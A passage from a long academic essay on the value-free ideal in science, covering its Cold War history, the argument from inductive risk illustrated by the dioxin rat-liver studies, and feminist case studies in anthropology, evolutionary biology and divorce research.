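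New professional standards may have made the difference. Edgar notes that professions are not always apolitical, since the American Medical Association openly campaigns on health policy. But after the war, philosophers increasingly defined their profession by one method, the analysis of language and logic. In the introductory essay to a 1949 anthology, Herbert Feigl, another member of the Vienna Circle, said that such analysis could guide social reform but not prescribe it. Arthur Pap conceded in a textbook of the same year that analytic philosophers could affect society only indirectly, by curing people of confused thinking. This definition excluded Hook's liberal arguments from philosophy as well as Neurath's socialist ones. Edgar bases this explanation mainly on a few anthologies and textbooks and presents it as tentative.

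In *The National Science Foundation and philosophy of science's withdrawal from social concerns*, Vaesen and Katzav (2019) look instead at who controlled grants and journals. They argue that logical empiricists who favored a value-free philosophy of science set the policies of the NSF's program in the history and philosophy of science, and went further than its senior administrators required. They suggest that the editors of *Philosophy of Science* and *The Journal of Philosophy* also contributed. They consider the political climate an indirect influence at most.

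Dewulf replies that no one has documented any such restriction. The NSF official who reported on the program's start defended the program partly as a way to make scientists aware of how their work relates to other human activities. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, who advised the program, included the social conditions of science in his own lectures on the field. Nagel's worksheet for a meeting in March 1959 lists four proposals in philosophy of science, and Dewulf thinks two of them might count as value-laden. Nagel rejected one of these and accepted the other, and he also rejected a proposal by Feigl on the concepts of physics. Four proposals are too few to show a pattern. The NSF did not publish records of these meetings and most advisers did not keep their reports, so the evidence that would settle the question may not exist.

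The history of the journal *Philosophy of Science* is better documented. Its first editor, William Malisoff, wanted scientists and lay readers to be able to follow it. When he died in 1947, Carnap, Reichenbach and their allies tried to take it over and lost to C. West Churchman, who wrote that the field should not become "respectable" in the eyes of experts. Logical empiricists shunned the journal for the next decade. In 1956 Nagel complained to its governing board about its quality, and the board began to look for a new editor. The board's president, C. J. Ducasse, told Churchman in 1958 that he would welcome papers on the sociology of science, among other subjects, but only if they were competent.

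The board's first choice declined, and Richard Rudner took over in 1959. He was an odd choice if the new editor was supposed to keep values out of the journal. In 1953 he had published there what is still the best-known attack on the value-free ideal, arguing that scientists must make value judgments when they decide how much evidence is enough. Rudner could have held this view and still preferred technical papers, and he filled his editorial board with professional philosophers who did not work on science and society. But he is unlikely to have wanted to suppress discussion of values in science, and the journal devoted a whole issue to the subject in 1962.

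Dewulf thinks that the study of science and society lacked a model for others to follow. Philosophy of science became a separate specialty within philosophy departments only after 1959, and students learned it from works such as Hempel's on explanation. No comparable work existed on science and society. Vaesen and Katzav list philosophers who might have filled the gap, but four of them had each published only one relevant paper in the journal in the 1950s, which no one else cited, and six had never published there. When the Philosophy of Science Association held its first separate conference in 1968, no one submitted a paper on values.

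This is good evidence against a purge, but weaker evidence that philosophers were free to work on anything they liked. People seldom submit papers they expect a field to consider irrelevant, and philosophers would have learned to expect that from Edgar's textbooks. The two explanations are more compatible with each other than either is with a deliberate policy of exclusion.

### The social contract for science

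In *The social contract for science and the value-free ideal* (2024), Heather Douglas and T. Y. Branch trace the ideal to an unwritten understanding between scientists and governments after the Second World War. The public would pay for basic research, scientists would decide what to study, and society would benefit later when other people applied the results.

The understanding grew out of a dispute over whether governments should plan research. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), the British scientist J. D. Bernal argued that researchers should work with governments and let public needs shape what they studied. In the United States, Senator Harley Kilgore proposed from 1942 to direct research funds toward such needs and to spread them among the states. John Baker and Michael Polanyi founded the Society for Freedom in Science to oppose plans of this kind, and the physicist Percy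 Bridgman joined them. They wanted basic researchers to follow their curiosity. Bridgman argued in 1947, two years after the atomic bombs, that people who seek knowledge for its own sake are not responsible for its effects on society. He thought the search for truth was too hard for scientists to take on this responsibility as well.

Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, argued in his 1945 report *Science: The Endless Frontier* that taxpayers should pay for basic research. He said that it supplies the knowledge that others later turn into consumer products, better health and military security, but that private companies will not fund it because the returns are too distant. Critics later named this path from basic research to practical use the linear model.

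The contract supports the value-free ideal by holding that basic researchers are not responsible for the harm their mistakes would do. The argument from inductive risk works only if scientists should care about that harm. If they need not, only epistemic values remain to determine how much evidence is enough. Douglas and Branch see this reasoning in Isaac Levi and Carl Hempel, who both separated the search for truth from practical applications when they discussed the argument in the early 1960s.

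This resemblance does not show that science policy shaped the philosophers' views. Douglas and Branch themselves say that the policy debates did not deal with the ideal. People had been distinguishing pure from applied science in this sense since the second half of the nineteenth century, so Levi and Hempel did not need to learn the distinction from Bush. The contract was also stricter than the ideal in one respect, because it kept social concerns out of even the choice of problems in basic research. Douglas and Branch suggest that philosophers were more relaxed about this partly because of Reichenbach's distinction between discovery and justification.

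In another respect the contract was looser, since it excused only basic researchers from thinking about the effects of their work. A toxicologist who tests a solvent for a health agency is doing applied science, so she would still have to think about them. Bridgman's reasoning therefore supports value freedom best in fields such as cosmology, where mistakes rarely hurt anyone, and gives it little support in research that regulators use.

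The contract may also help with Edgar's puzzle about the missing liberal philosophy of science. Polanyi and Baker gave opening talks at a 1953 conference on science and freedom in Hamburg, organized by the Congress for Cultural Freedom, which the CIA heavily supported. Edward Shils, who had edited Weber's essays in English, reported that the participants wanted governments to pay for research without directing it. Some German scientists insisted that researchers had to be concerned about the consequences of their work, but Shils dismissed this as a distraction. These people did have a liberal and anti-communist view of science, but their main political demand was that governments leave scientists alone, so a philosopher who kept politics out of her work was already doing what they recommended.

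### The positivism dispute in West Germany

German sociologists took up the argument again at a conference in Tübingen in 1961, which began what became known as the positivism dispute. Karl Popper, later joined by Hans Albert, argued against Theodor Adorno, later joined by Jürgen Habermas. Adorno and Habermas belonged to the Frankfurt School of social theory and called their opponents positivists, although Popper considered himself a critic of positivism. Both sides accepted that sociologists cannot avoid value judgments that influence their conclusions. Popper and Albert thought that sociologists should respond by stating testable hypotheses and trying to refute them. Adorno and Habermas objected that society shapes which hypotheses sociologists are able to think of, so sociologists can test all of their hypotheses without ever questioning the society as a whole. The objection has some force,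 because no one can test a hypothesis that no one has proposed, but it is mainly about which questions sociologists ask, and the value-free ideal already allows values to influence those.

### Whether a political origin would refute the ideal

If Reisch is right, philosophers settled on value freedom because political pressure had removed the people who would have opposed it, but the ideal could still be correct. Reichenbach's distinction implies that whether people should hold a view depends on the reasons for and against it, even when fear explains why they hold it. Weber had also defended a version of value freedom decades before the Cold War, and he used it to argue that universities should admit socialists and anarchists.

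The history does weaken some arguments for the ideal. If philosophers agreed on it mainly because potential critics lost their funding or never entered the field, their agreement is poor evidence that they were right. Anyone who defends the ideal by saying that basic researchers owe society only good science must also defend that premise. Douglas argued in 2003 that scientists have the same duty as everyone else to consider the harm they can foresee. Douglas and Branch add that the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the International Science Council now hold scientists responsible for considering the effects of all their research. Douglas and Branch conclude that the value-free ideal must be abandoned.

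This conclusion is hasty. A scientist who accepts responsibility for foreseeable harm might refuse a dangerous project, or report her uncertainty so fully that other people can decide what to do about it. Either way, she would act on her moral values without letting them influence which hypotheses she accepts.

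## Why the cost of error may set the standard of evidence

According to the argument from inductive risk, how much evidence a scientist should require before accepting a hypothesis depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. Brown calls it the most influential argument against the value-free ideal in the recent literature, and arguably the strongest. If it is sound, a toxicologist who cares about foreseeable harm must sometimes consider it when she decides what to conclude, because choosing her projects carefully and reporting honestly aren't always enough to meet her responsibilities.

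### Two rules about belief

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), William James pointed out that people who want knowledge try both to believe the truth and to avoid error, and that they tend to confuse the two rules. A person can avoid all error by believing nothing, but then she learns nothing, and if she believes whatever she hears, she picks up many errors along with many truths. The mathematician William Clifford had written that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James answered that this only expressed Clifford's fear of being fooled, and compared him to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

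James was defending religious faith, and he did not think his argument changed much for science. Scientists can nearly always wait for better evidence, he said, because it makes no difference to most people whether they have a theory of X-rays yet. He contrasted scientists with judges, who have to decide on the best evidence available at the time. But a toxicologist who advises a regulator is more like James's judge, since workers go on breathing the solvent while she waits.

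C. West Churchman, who later edited *Philosophy of Science*, applied the problem to science in general in *Statistics, Pragmatics, Induction* (1948). He cited a 1933 paper by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson on how to test statistical hypotheses. A test can indicate an effect that isn't there or miss one that is, and whoever designs it has to decide which error to guard against more. Neyman wrote in a textbook that this choice is subjective.

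### Rudner's argument

Rudner's attack on the value-free ideal, *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), came five years later. He set aside the familiar points that scientists must choose their problems and have preferences, since defenders of value freedom can grant both. He wanted to find a value judgment within the scientific method itself. His argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
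2. No evidence ever completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, in the ethical sense, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists, as scientists, therefore make value judgments.

Rudner compared two factory inspectors. One tests the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and the other tests the hypothesis that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. Both judge a whole batch from a sample. The first inspector should demand much more confidence, because patients may die if she is wrong. Rudner also wondered how improbable an uncontrollable chain reaction had to be before the Manhattan Project scientists would set off the first atomic bomb, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

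The argument worried empiricists because it does not depend on a special theory of values. Richard Jeffrey opposed it in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), but acknowledged that many empiricists accepted the premises used by Churchman, Rudner and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The obvious premise to deny is the first, that scientists accept or reject hypotheses, since one could say they should only report how probable a hypothesis is. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a hypothesis about that probability.

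John Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, considers Rudner's analysis exaggerated at best. He says most scientific hypotheses are mundane, and errors about them would have no grave consequences for anyone. He also thinks Rudner shows only that scientists make ethical judgments as members of society, which few people doubt. The first objection limits how often Rudner's argument applies, but the argument still applies to toxicology. The second depends on whether accepting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. A health agency that asks a toxicologist whether a solvent causes cancer is consulting her as a scientist, so in her case, at least, it is hard to argue that she answers in some other role.

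### Calculating the standard

Decision theory makes Rudner's fourth premise more exact. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) starts from the work of Carl Hempel, who introduced the term "inductive risk". Hempel pointed out that a scientist who follows a rule for accepting hypotheses may accept a true hypothesis, reject a false one, accept a false one or reject a true one. He argued that nobody can say whether the rule is adequate without first deciding how good or bad each outcome is.

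Suppose a toxicologist must either assert that a chemical is harmful or decline to, and that the evidence gives a probability p that it is harmful. Count the cost of a correct verdict as zero. If she asserts harm, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so her expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If she does not, her expected cost is p × C(miss). Asserting harm is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C(false alarm) < p × C(miss),

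and solving for p gives

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)].

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, we can assign a loss of 9 to a miss and 1 to a false alarm, which makes the threshold 0.1. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.9. Suppose the evidence makes it 30 percent probable that the chemical is harmful. In the first case, the expected loss is 0.7 for asserting harm and 2.7 for staying silent, so she should assert it. In the second, it is 6.3 for asserting harm and 0.3 for staying silent, so she should not. Two toxicologists who agree completely about the evidence could therefore reach opposite verdicts because they weigh the two errors differently.

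People already use very different thresholds of evidence outside science. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas gives the example of emergency rooms, which treat many patients for heart attacks they are not having to miss as few real ones as possible. Courts do the reverse and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

The threshold depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other. If both errors become a hundred times worse, the threshold doesn't change, although the toxicologist then has more reason to pay for another study before she decides. Rudner is therefore slightly loose when he says that how sure people need to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. His drug inspector needs a high standard because poisoning patients is so much worse than throwing away a good batch. If it is 999 times as bad, she should accept that the drug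 is safe only when the probability that it is safe is above 0.999. Shipping a bad batch of buckles may be about as bad as scrapping a good one, in which case the probability that the batch is good only needs to be above 0.5.

The costs do not change p, either. In *The scope of inductive risk*, P. D. Magnus (2021) explains that the relevant values are all conditional: how good or bad it is to believe something if it is true, and how good or bad if it is false. It is bad to have cancer, but if someone has it, it is good for her to believe that she does. Her wish to be healthy has no bearing on whether she has cancer, but what she would lose by ignoring a real tumor affects how much evidence she should need before seeing a doctor. Magnus also counts the benefits of being right, which some philosophers leave out of the argument. The formula can include them if each cost measures how much worse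 an error is than the correct verdict.

The derivation assumes that someone can measure lost health and lost profits on one scale, which is often doubtful. But a scientist who can tell only that one error is far worse than the other still has a reason to demand more evidence before risking it.

### Errors before the final verdict

Rudner and Hempel wrote about the decision to accept a hypothesis. Douglas added that scientists take inductive risks earlier, when they choose a method, classify their data and pick assumptions for interpreting it. A policymaker who reads only the final report will not know about most of these decisions and so cannot correct for them.

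Her first example is the level of statistical significance. In a cancer study, some undosed animals also develop tumors, so researchers must decide how large a difference between the dosed and undosed groups to treat as real. At the usual 5 percent level, a test will give a positive result about one time in twenty when there is no effect. This is not the probability that a given positive result is wrong, although Rudner's description suggests that it is. A stricter level means fewer false alarms but more missed effects. False alarms may burden industry with unnecessary regulation, and missed effects may harm public health. Researchers usually space doses about a factor of ten apart, so if they miss an effect at one dose, they may set the supposedly safe level at least ten times too high.

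Researchers can reduce both kinds of error by using more animals, but this is expensive. Douglas cites a 1996 estimate that a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. Most researchers follow the convention of their field or the default in their software. Douglas does not claim that this has worked badly, but the philosopher Carl Cranor does. He estimates that the standard conventions produce too many misses, and that these misses do society more harm than the false alarms the conventions prevent would have done.

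### Three readings of the same slides

Douglas's best example comes from research on 2,3,7,8-TCDD, the most toxic dioxin. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published the first long-term study of whether it causes cancer. They gave rats one of three doses for two years, killed them, and put tissue samples on slides. Regulators relied heavily on the results for female rats' livers.

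Pathologists have read those liver slides at least three times. After the original reading, Robert Squire reexamined them in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1990 a contractor assembled seven pathologists to read them for the paper industry. Each reading used the same tissue, so any difference in the counts comes from how people classified it. The table shows how many of the female rats examined had liver tumors, benign or malignant, according to each reading.

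| Daily dose (nanograms per kilogram of body weight) | 1978, Dow Chemical | 1980, for the EPA | 1990, for the paper industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

At the middle dose, Squire found tumors in 54 percent of the rats and the 1990 group found them in 18 percent. At the highest dose, the number of rats with malignant tumors fell from 11 in the first reading to 4 in the last. All three readings still showed a statistically significant increase at the two higher doses and none at the lowest. The pathologists disagreed about dioxin's potency, which regulators need to know to set a limit. The choice of significance level could also have mattered, because the 1990 result at the middle dose was significant at the 1 percent level but not at the 0.1 percent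 level. Researchers who insisted on the stricter level would have found an effect at that dose in the first two readings and none in the third.

In the mid-1980s, pathologists adopted a new system for classifying abnormal rat livers, partly to make such judgments clearer. The seven experts used it in 1990 and still disagreed, so they voted. In the article reporting their work, agreement among at least four of them counted as consensus, though Douglas points out that this is only a majority.

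A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth noncancerous will raise few false alarms but make dioxin look safer than it is. Calling them all malignant will protect the public better but may impose needless costs on industry. Regulators relied heavily on these slides, so the effects were easy to foresee, and Maine relaxed its water standards after the 1990 reading. Douglas concludes that pathologists should consider these consequences when deciding how to handle doubtful cases.

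One alternative is to hide from the pathologists which rats received dioxin. If they are equally strict with every slide, their strictness might affect both groups alike and leave the difference between them about the same. Douglas supports this as a guard against people seeing what they want to see, but argues that it could not fully work here. Livers from the two higher doses showed signs of acute poisoning that a pathologist would recognize, and most of the doubtful growths were in those livers. The tumor counts support her argument. At the middle dose, the difference in tumor rates between dosed and undosed rats was about 35 percentage points in Squire's reading but only 16 in the 1990 reading, so the differences in classification did not cancel out.

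The classification system had changed as well as the sponsor, so the figures don't establish that the paper industry's funding influenced the counts. Douglas's argument doesn't depend on such influence, because even seven impartial pathologists would have needed some policy for doubtful growths, and any policy would have made one kind of error more likely.

### Whether there is a safe dose

The scientists also had to decide what the tumor counts implied about doses below those they had tested. Under a threshold model, a chemical has no effect below a certain dose, so regulators can find a level that is completely safe. Under a linear model, researchers draw a line from the tested doses back to zero, so even a tiny dose carries some risk.

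Toxicologists have good reasons for each model. They have long held that the dose makes the poison, which suggests a threshold. But research on radiation indicated that a single hit could turn one cell cancerous, and US regulators assume the same of chemicals that damage DNA. Dioxin fits neither case neatly. Douglas treats it as a promoter, a substance that helps existing cancerous cells grow but does not cause the original mutation.

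The lack of a significant increase in tumors among rats at the lowest dose does not show that there is a threshold, because a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal an increase of one percentage point. In a million people, an increase of that size would mean 10,000 additional cases. Douglas reports that the US standard for acceptable lifetime risk was one case in a million, so the study could not have distinguished a safe dose from one with thousands of times the acceptable risk.

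Supporters of a threshold had a better argument based on liver damage. In the 1990 reading, all 18 livers with tumors at the highest dose and eight of the nine at the middle dose showed acute damage. Dioxin may have caused tumors only by killing liver cells, which the liver then had to replace quickly. If so, a dose too small to poison the liver would not cause tumors there. Opponents could reply that the damage might have accompanied the tumors without causing them, and that dioxin also promotes tumors in other organs.

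Countries that assumed a threshold below which dioxin is harmless allowed about 100 times as much of it in the environment as countries, such as the United States, that used models without one. Douglas argues that scientists should consider which mistake would be worse when choosing assumptions. This is easier to defend as a rule for accepting an assumption than for believing it. The harm that a mistaken threshold would do is a reason not to assume one when advising a regulator, but it is not evidence that low doses are dangerous.

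### The appeal to moral responsibility

In *Sensational Science, Archaic Hominin Genetics, and Amplified Inductive Risk* (2021), Joyce Havstad defends Douglas's argument and holds that it is different from Rudner's and stronger. Brown and Jacob Stegenga, one of the philosophers who have tried to revive the value-free ideal, built on her work to reconstruct the argument as numbered premises. The reconstruction, as Brown reports it, has two parts.

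The first part concerns responsibility. Scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else. They would not if they were free to ignore the predictable consequences of their errors, because then they would not be responsible for what they do as scientists. So they ought to consider those consequences.

The second part of the argument is that non-epistemic values have a legitimate role in the internal stages of science where scientists ought to consider inductive risks and weighing those risks means considering non-epistemic consequences. The errors in the dioxin studies clearly had such consequences, so, contrary to the value-free ideal, non-epistemic values had a legitimate role in classifying the slides and interpreting the counts.

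In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas defends the claim about equal responsibility by asking what could excuse scientists from it. The law treats people who ignore the risks they impose on others as negligent or reckless. Scientists might be exempt if knowledge were worth any sacrifice, but societies evidently do not think it is, since they restrict experiments on human subjects and have canceled expensive projects such as the superconducting supercollider. Scientists might also be exempt if someone else considered the consequences for them. A defense lawyer, for instance, need not weigh the harm a guilty client may do after an acquittal, because the prosecutor and the court protect other interests. Douglas thinks outsiders could do this for scientists only by supervising research very closely, and that the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits.

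Havstad thinks the first premise of the second part is the only one that can plausibly be attacked, and most defenders of the ideal have in effect attacked it. They can agree that scientists are responsible for foreseeable harm but deny that this entitles them to let moral values influence what they accept. They usually propose that scientists defer the decision to the people who will use the results, or hedge their claims until there is little risk of error, but Havstad thinks neither is workable.

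She also considers whether scientists could settle uncertain cases by tossing a coin or by consulting epistemic values alone. She replies that scientists ordinarily demand stricter evidence when an error would matter more, and that anyone who adopted one of these unusual procedures to keep values out would have non-epistemic reasons for doing so. The second reply is weaker, because a rule can have a moral purpose without requiring moral judgments from the people who apply it, as when a lottery is adopted for fairness. The problem with the coin is that it would ignore a difference between the two errors that is obvious to everyone involved.

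Another objection is that the argument leaves the most important part of the ideal intact. In *The Risk of Using Inductive Risk to Challenge the Value-Free Ideal*, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann point out that the argument shares the assumption of the ideal's defenders that moral and social values should never determine what counts as evidence. Douglas accepts that part of the ideal, so a defender who wanted to keep values only out of judgments about how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis could accept her whole argument. But most people understand the ideal to also cover how scientists classify data and whether they accept hypotheses, and the argument does count against keeping values out of those decisions.

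### Where the argument applies

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion covers only research in which errors have foreseeable non-epistemic consequences. Douglas gives the example of physicists who study the coherence of atom beams. It is hard to imagine how their mistakes could hurt anyone, so they need not consult moral values. She adds that scientists can also ignore the consequences of error when they are practically certain, just as people ignore the chance that a meteorite will hit them. Other research will probably be useful in ways nobody can yet predict, and she would judge it case by case. She thinks work like the atom-beam research makes up a shrinking share of science because funders increasingly want some eventual use.

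Magnus defends the broader claim that anyone who makes a judgment of fact trades the chance of being right against the risk of being wrong. This applies even to judgments about atom beams, but there the trade-off may involve only how much physicists want an answer. The claim therefore does not provide a moral objection to value freedom in every field.

Magnus also doubts that the values in these trade-offs always belong to the scientist. A hospital technician who follows a standard procedure for blood tests may not know how its designers balanced false alarms against misses. That balance still affects every result she reports, and it may persist long after anyone remembers the reasons for it. Asking her to weigh the consequences of each judgment would accomplish little, because only the people who set the procedure can change the balance.

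Another of Magnus's examples is the physician Barry Marshall, who came to believe that bacteria cause stomach ulcers while the evidence was still equivocal. Marshall's research money was running out, and without a breakthrough he would have had to look for work in private practice. He swallowed the bacteria, became ill, and later shared a Nobel Prize. Magnus thinks that both Marshall and his more cautious colleagues can count as responsible, since they had different things at stake. This is more troubling than he allows, because the formula for the threshold works equally well with a scientist's career prospects or Dow Chemical's profits in place of the public's health. The argument from inductive risk therefore shows that someone's costs must set the standard of evidence without showing whose.

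## Feminist case studies of assumptions behind the evidence

From the 1970s onward, feminist scientists and philosophers asked what makes data count as evidence for one hypothesis rather than another. This is a different problem from inductive risk, which concerns how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Helen Longino argued that background assumptions link data to hypotheses, and that scientists often hold these assumptions without noticing. If everyone in a field takes it for granted that men lead and women follow, even careful and honest researchers may interpret their data to fit that assumption.

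### How assumptions turn data into evidence

Longino explains in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* (2004) that a correlation between a hormone and a behavior becomes evidence of a cause when researchers assume that hormones regulate the processes in which they occur and are not merely side effects. Suppose researchers find that girls exposed to high levels of a hormone before birth play more roughly than other girls. This finding supports the claim that the hormone causes rough play only if hormones control this kind of behavior. Someone who thinks that parents treat these girls differently could take the same finding as evidence about upbringing.

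Scientists often use data about what happens together to support hypotheses about what causes what. Logic alone does not justify that step, so they need a further premise, and social values may influence which premise seems obvious to them. Intemann (2005), in *Feminism, Underdetermination, and Values in Science*, calls this the gap argument. Neurath used values only to break ties, but in Longino's account they may enter earlier, through background assumptions that help determine which hypothesis the facts support.

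In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), Longino still calls observations and experiments the least defeasible grounds for judging a theory. Scientists can also test many of their assumptions, such as whether a telescope distorts light, although each test relies on other assumptions. Longino's remedy for unnoticed assumptions is criticism from people who do not share them.

### Hunters and gatherers

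Scientific American's *The Theory That Men Evolved to Hunt and Women Evolved to Gather* describes the man-the-hunter theory, in which hunting was a major driver of human evolution and men hunted while women looked after children and the home. The theory shares its name with a 1966 conference on hunter-gatherers. Anthropologists had rejected its cruder popular versions as early as the 1950s. In the 1960s and 1970s, women entering the field asked what women had been doing while the men hunted. According to IAI's *The myth of man the hunter*, they argued that hunting supplied only a small fraction of the calories people needed and that gathering sustained their communities. In the woman-the-gatherer account, women's work in finding and preparing plants did much to shape human evolution.

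Longino used the chipped stones found near early human remains to show how each side could cite the same data as support. The stones are evidence of the importance of hunting if men made them to kill and butcher animals, but of gathering if women made them to dig up and prepare plants. A sharp stone can do either job, and its shape does not show who used it. Digging sticks and baskets rot, so archaeologists who judge an activity's importance by the tools that survive will tend to underrate gathering.

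Better methods have closed part of this gap. In 1981 Lawrence Keeley and Nicholas Toth used a microscope to examine stone tools about 1.5 million years old from Koobi Fora in Kenya, and found polish left by meat on some edges and by wood or soft plants on others. To interpret the polish, they had to assume that ancient tools wore the same way as modern copies. That assumption is easy to test and has nothing to do with the sexes. But even knowing exactly what each tool cut would not show whether a man or a woman had used it.

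Researchers therefore often turn to living or recently described foragers. In a 2023 *PLoS ONE* survey, *The Myth of Man the Hunter*, Abigail Anderson and colleagues found explicit information about hunting for 63 foraging societies and reported that women hunted in 50 of them (79 percent). Women hunted large game in about a third of the societies for which the survey recorded the animals' size. The press liked the result, as Stewart-Williams notes in *Is "Man the Hunter" a Myth?* A researcher who has worked with hunter-gatherers complained to SAPIENS, an anthropology magazine, that the media took it to mean women hunted as much as men.

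The 79 percent figure counts societies, not hunts, so it cannot show that. If women had joined one hunt in a hundred in each of the 50 societies, the figure would be the same. In a 2024 reply in *Evolution and Human Behavior*, Vivek Venkataraman and other specialists on hunter-gatherers also reported that the survey had a biased sample and numerous coding errors. They agreed that women sometimes hunt, but said that every known contemporary foraging society divides work by gender and that men hunt more often.

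The reply weakens the claim that man the hunter is a myth, but it does not restore the old theory. Men may do most of the hunting in a society that gets most of its food from gathering, and reports on recent foragers are evidence about early humans only if the two groups lived in similar ways. The dispute also shows that assumptions can mislead people who want to correct a male bias. Recording only whether women hunt is a reasonable way to test the claim that they never do, but a poor way to test whether men and women do the same work.

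### Explanations of female orgasm

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd found a more basic mistake when she reviewed about twenty evolutionary explanations of female orgasm in *The Case of the Female Orgasm* (2005). Nearly all of them treated it as an adaptation, a trait that evolved because it helped women leave more descendants. Some biologists thought it rewarded women for intercourse or strengthened the bond between partners, and others thought it drew sperm toward the egg.

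Many evolutionary explanations of female orgasm assumed that intercourse usually gives women orgasms, as it does men. Lloyd examined 32 studies of how often this happens and found that only about a quarter of women reliably had orgasms from intercourse alone. Most of the studies were available to the biologists who proposed the explanations. If orgasm evolved as a reward for intercourse, it is hard to see why intercourse so often fails to produce it, or why women who never have orgasms still conceive.

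Lloyd preferred an explanation that the anthropologist Donald Symons proposed in 1979. Male and female embryos begin with the same tissues. On Symons's view, women can have orgasms because natural selection favored orgasm in men, just as men have nipples because women need them. The biologists who ignored this possibility made a second assumption, that a trait like orgasm must have a function. Biologists also assume this about antlers and feathers, so the assumption has no obvious connection with beliefs about the sexes.

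The question remains open. Mihaela Pavličev and Günter Wagner proposed in 2016 that female orgasm descends from a reflex that triggered ovulation in early mammals, which would give it a function that humans have since lost. Lloyd's preferred explanation may be wrong, but her objection to the others stands, because it depends on published surveys that anyone can check. Some feminists disliked the explanation she preferred, which was Symons's, because it seemed to make women's sexuality an afterthought to men's, so she was not simply giving feminists the answer they wanted.

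### Two research programs on divorce

Values are easy to see in research on divorce, since people study it largely to find out whether it does harm. In *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* (2004), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson compares the work of the clinical psychologist Judith Wallerstein with *Separating Together* (1997), a study by Abigail Stewart and four colleagues. Wallerstein formed her idea of divorce from people she met in a clinical setting. She saw it as a trauma and a loss, and concluded that it scars children for life.

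Stewart's team were feminists, but they began unsure whether divorce freed women from bad marriages or let men abandon their wives. They treated divorce as a long process that could bring both loss and personal growth, and that changed a family without necessarily ending it. They found families through court records, followed them over time, and asked about their feelings as well as their health, money and children's behavior. Seventy percent of the women thought their personalities had improved since the divorce. Many had less money than before but were pleased to control it themselves.

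Anderson mainly criticizes Wallerstein's sample. People who go to a clinic are more likely to be having trouble, so studying them was bound to make divorce look worse than it is. Anderson does not object that Wallerstein started from the idea that divorce is a loss. With a fair sample, Wallerstein could still have found that the losses were small or that many families had none.

Anderson holds that value judgments must not "drive inquiry to a predetermined conclusion". Researchers may let their values shape their questions, concepts and measurements, as long as the evidence can still go against those values. Research can pass this test and still be quite one-sided. Someone who thinks of cancer as a genetic disease will look for genes and learn little about diet, which is fine unless he forgets what he left out. Anderson would say the same of a researcher who looks only for the losses in divorce,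 though Anderson thinks Stewart's approach is more fruitful because it can uncover evidence for both sides.

Stewart's team did find things they disliked. Some children seemed to suffer when their fathers visited regularly. The team analyzed the data further and found that this happened when the parents were still fighting, so each visit could bring another argument. They then realized that they should examine results they liked just as closely. One of these was that divorced mothers did better if they worked full-time. They looked again and found that this held for mothers who had worked before the divorce, but that mothers who had stayed at home did worse if they took a job.

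The most useful lesson of the case is to check welcome and unwelcome results equally hard, and a defender of the value-free ideal can adopt this rule without change. Stewart's team had a good reason not to compare divorced families with married ones, since couples who divorce differ from couples who stay together, even when both fight. Without that comparison, however, the study cannot show whether these families would have been worse off if the parents had stayed married. The 70 percent figure also depends on women judging themselves after a decision that many of them had reason to defend. Anderson replies that people have special, though not infallible, authority about their own well-being, so a study that left out their judgments would miss relevant evidence.

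In criticizing value freedom, Anderson grants for the sake of argument what Lacey calls impartiality and attacks only neutrality, which she takes to be the view that sound theories neither presuppose nor support value judgments. In *Comments on Anderson* (2006), Mills notes that Anderson goes beyond the argument that values will inevitably play some role and holds that they can improve research.

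Anderson also argues that facts can count against values. In her example, a woman, Diane, longs for a career in politics, wins office and finds that the work makes her miserable. Her unhappiness is evidence that politics is not worthwhile for her. Anderson concludes that dogmatism is the real danger in science, because people who can learn that their values were mistaken need not ignore the evidence. She adds that critics of feminist science contradict themselves when they warn that feminists will dismiss inconvenient facts, since a fact can be inconvenient for a value only if the fact bears on that value.

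Weber had a reply to this last point. A fact can show that a political program's methods do not work without showing that its goals are wrong. But Anderson is right that people also revise their goals, and a researcher who would give up a value in light of experience has less reason to avoid the data.

### Two readings of primatology

Feminists have disagreed about whether such corrections remove values from science or replace bad ones with better ones. Longino describes critics such as the biologist Ruth Hubbard, who thought that science should be value-free but wasn't, and so scientists needed to be more vigilant. Many feminist scientists worked in this spirit, using the ordinary tools of their fields to expose gender bias, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Science* notes. Longino herself thinks the answer is "more and different values".

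Primatology, the study of monkeys and apes, is a good test because both sides agree that it improved. Early field observers often wrote down whatever caught their attention, so their notes overrepresented large males fighting over rank. In 1974 Jeanne Altmann published an influential paper on how to sample behavior. She recommended, among other methods, choosing an animal in advance and recording what it did for a fixed time, however dull. Earlier accounts had portrayed females as passive, but Sarah Blaffer Hrdy and others later described females who competed, formed alliances and chose their mates.

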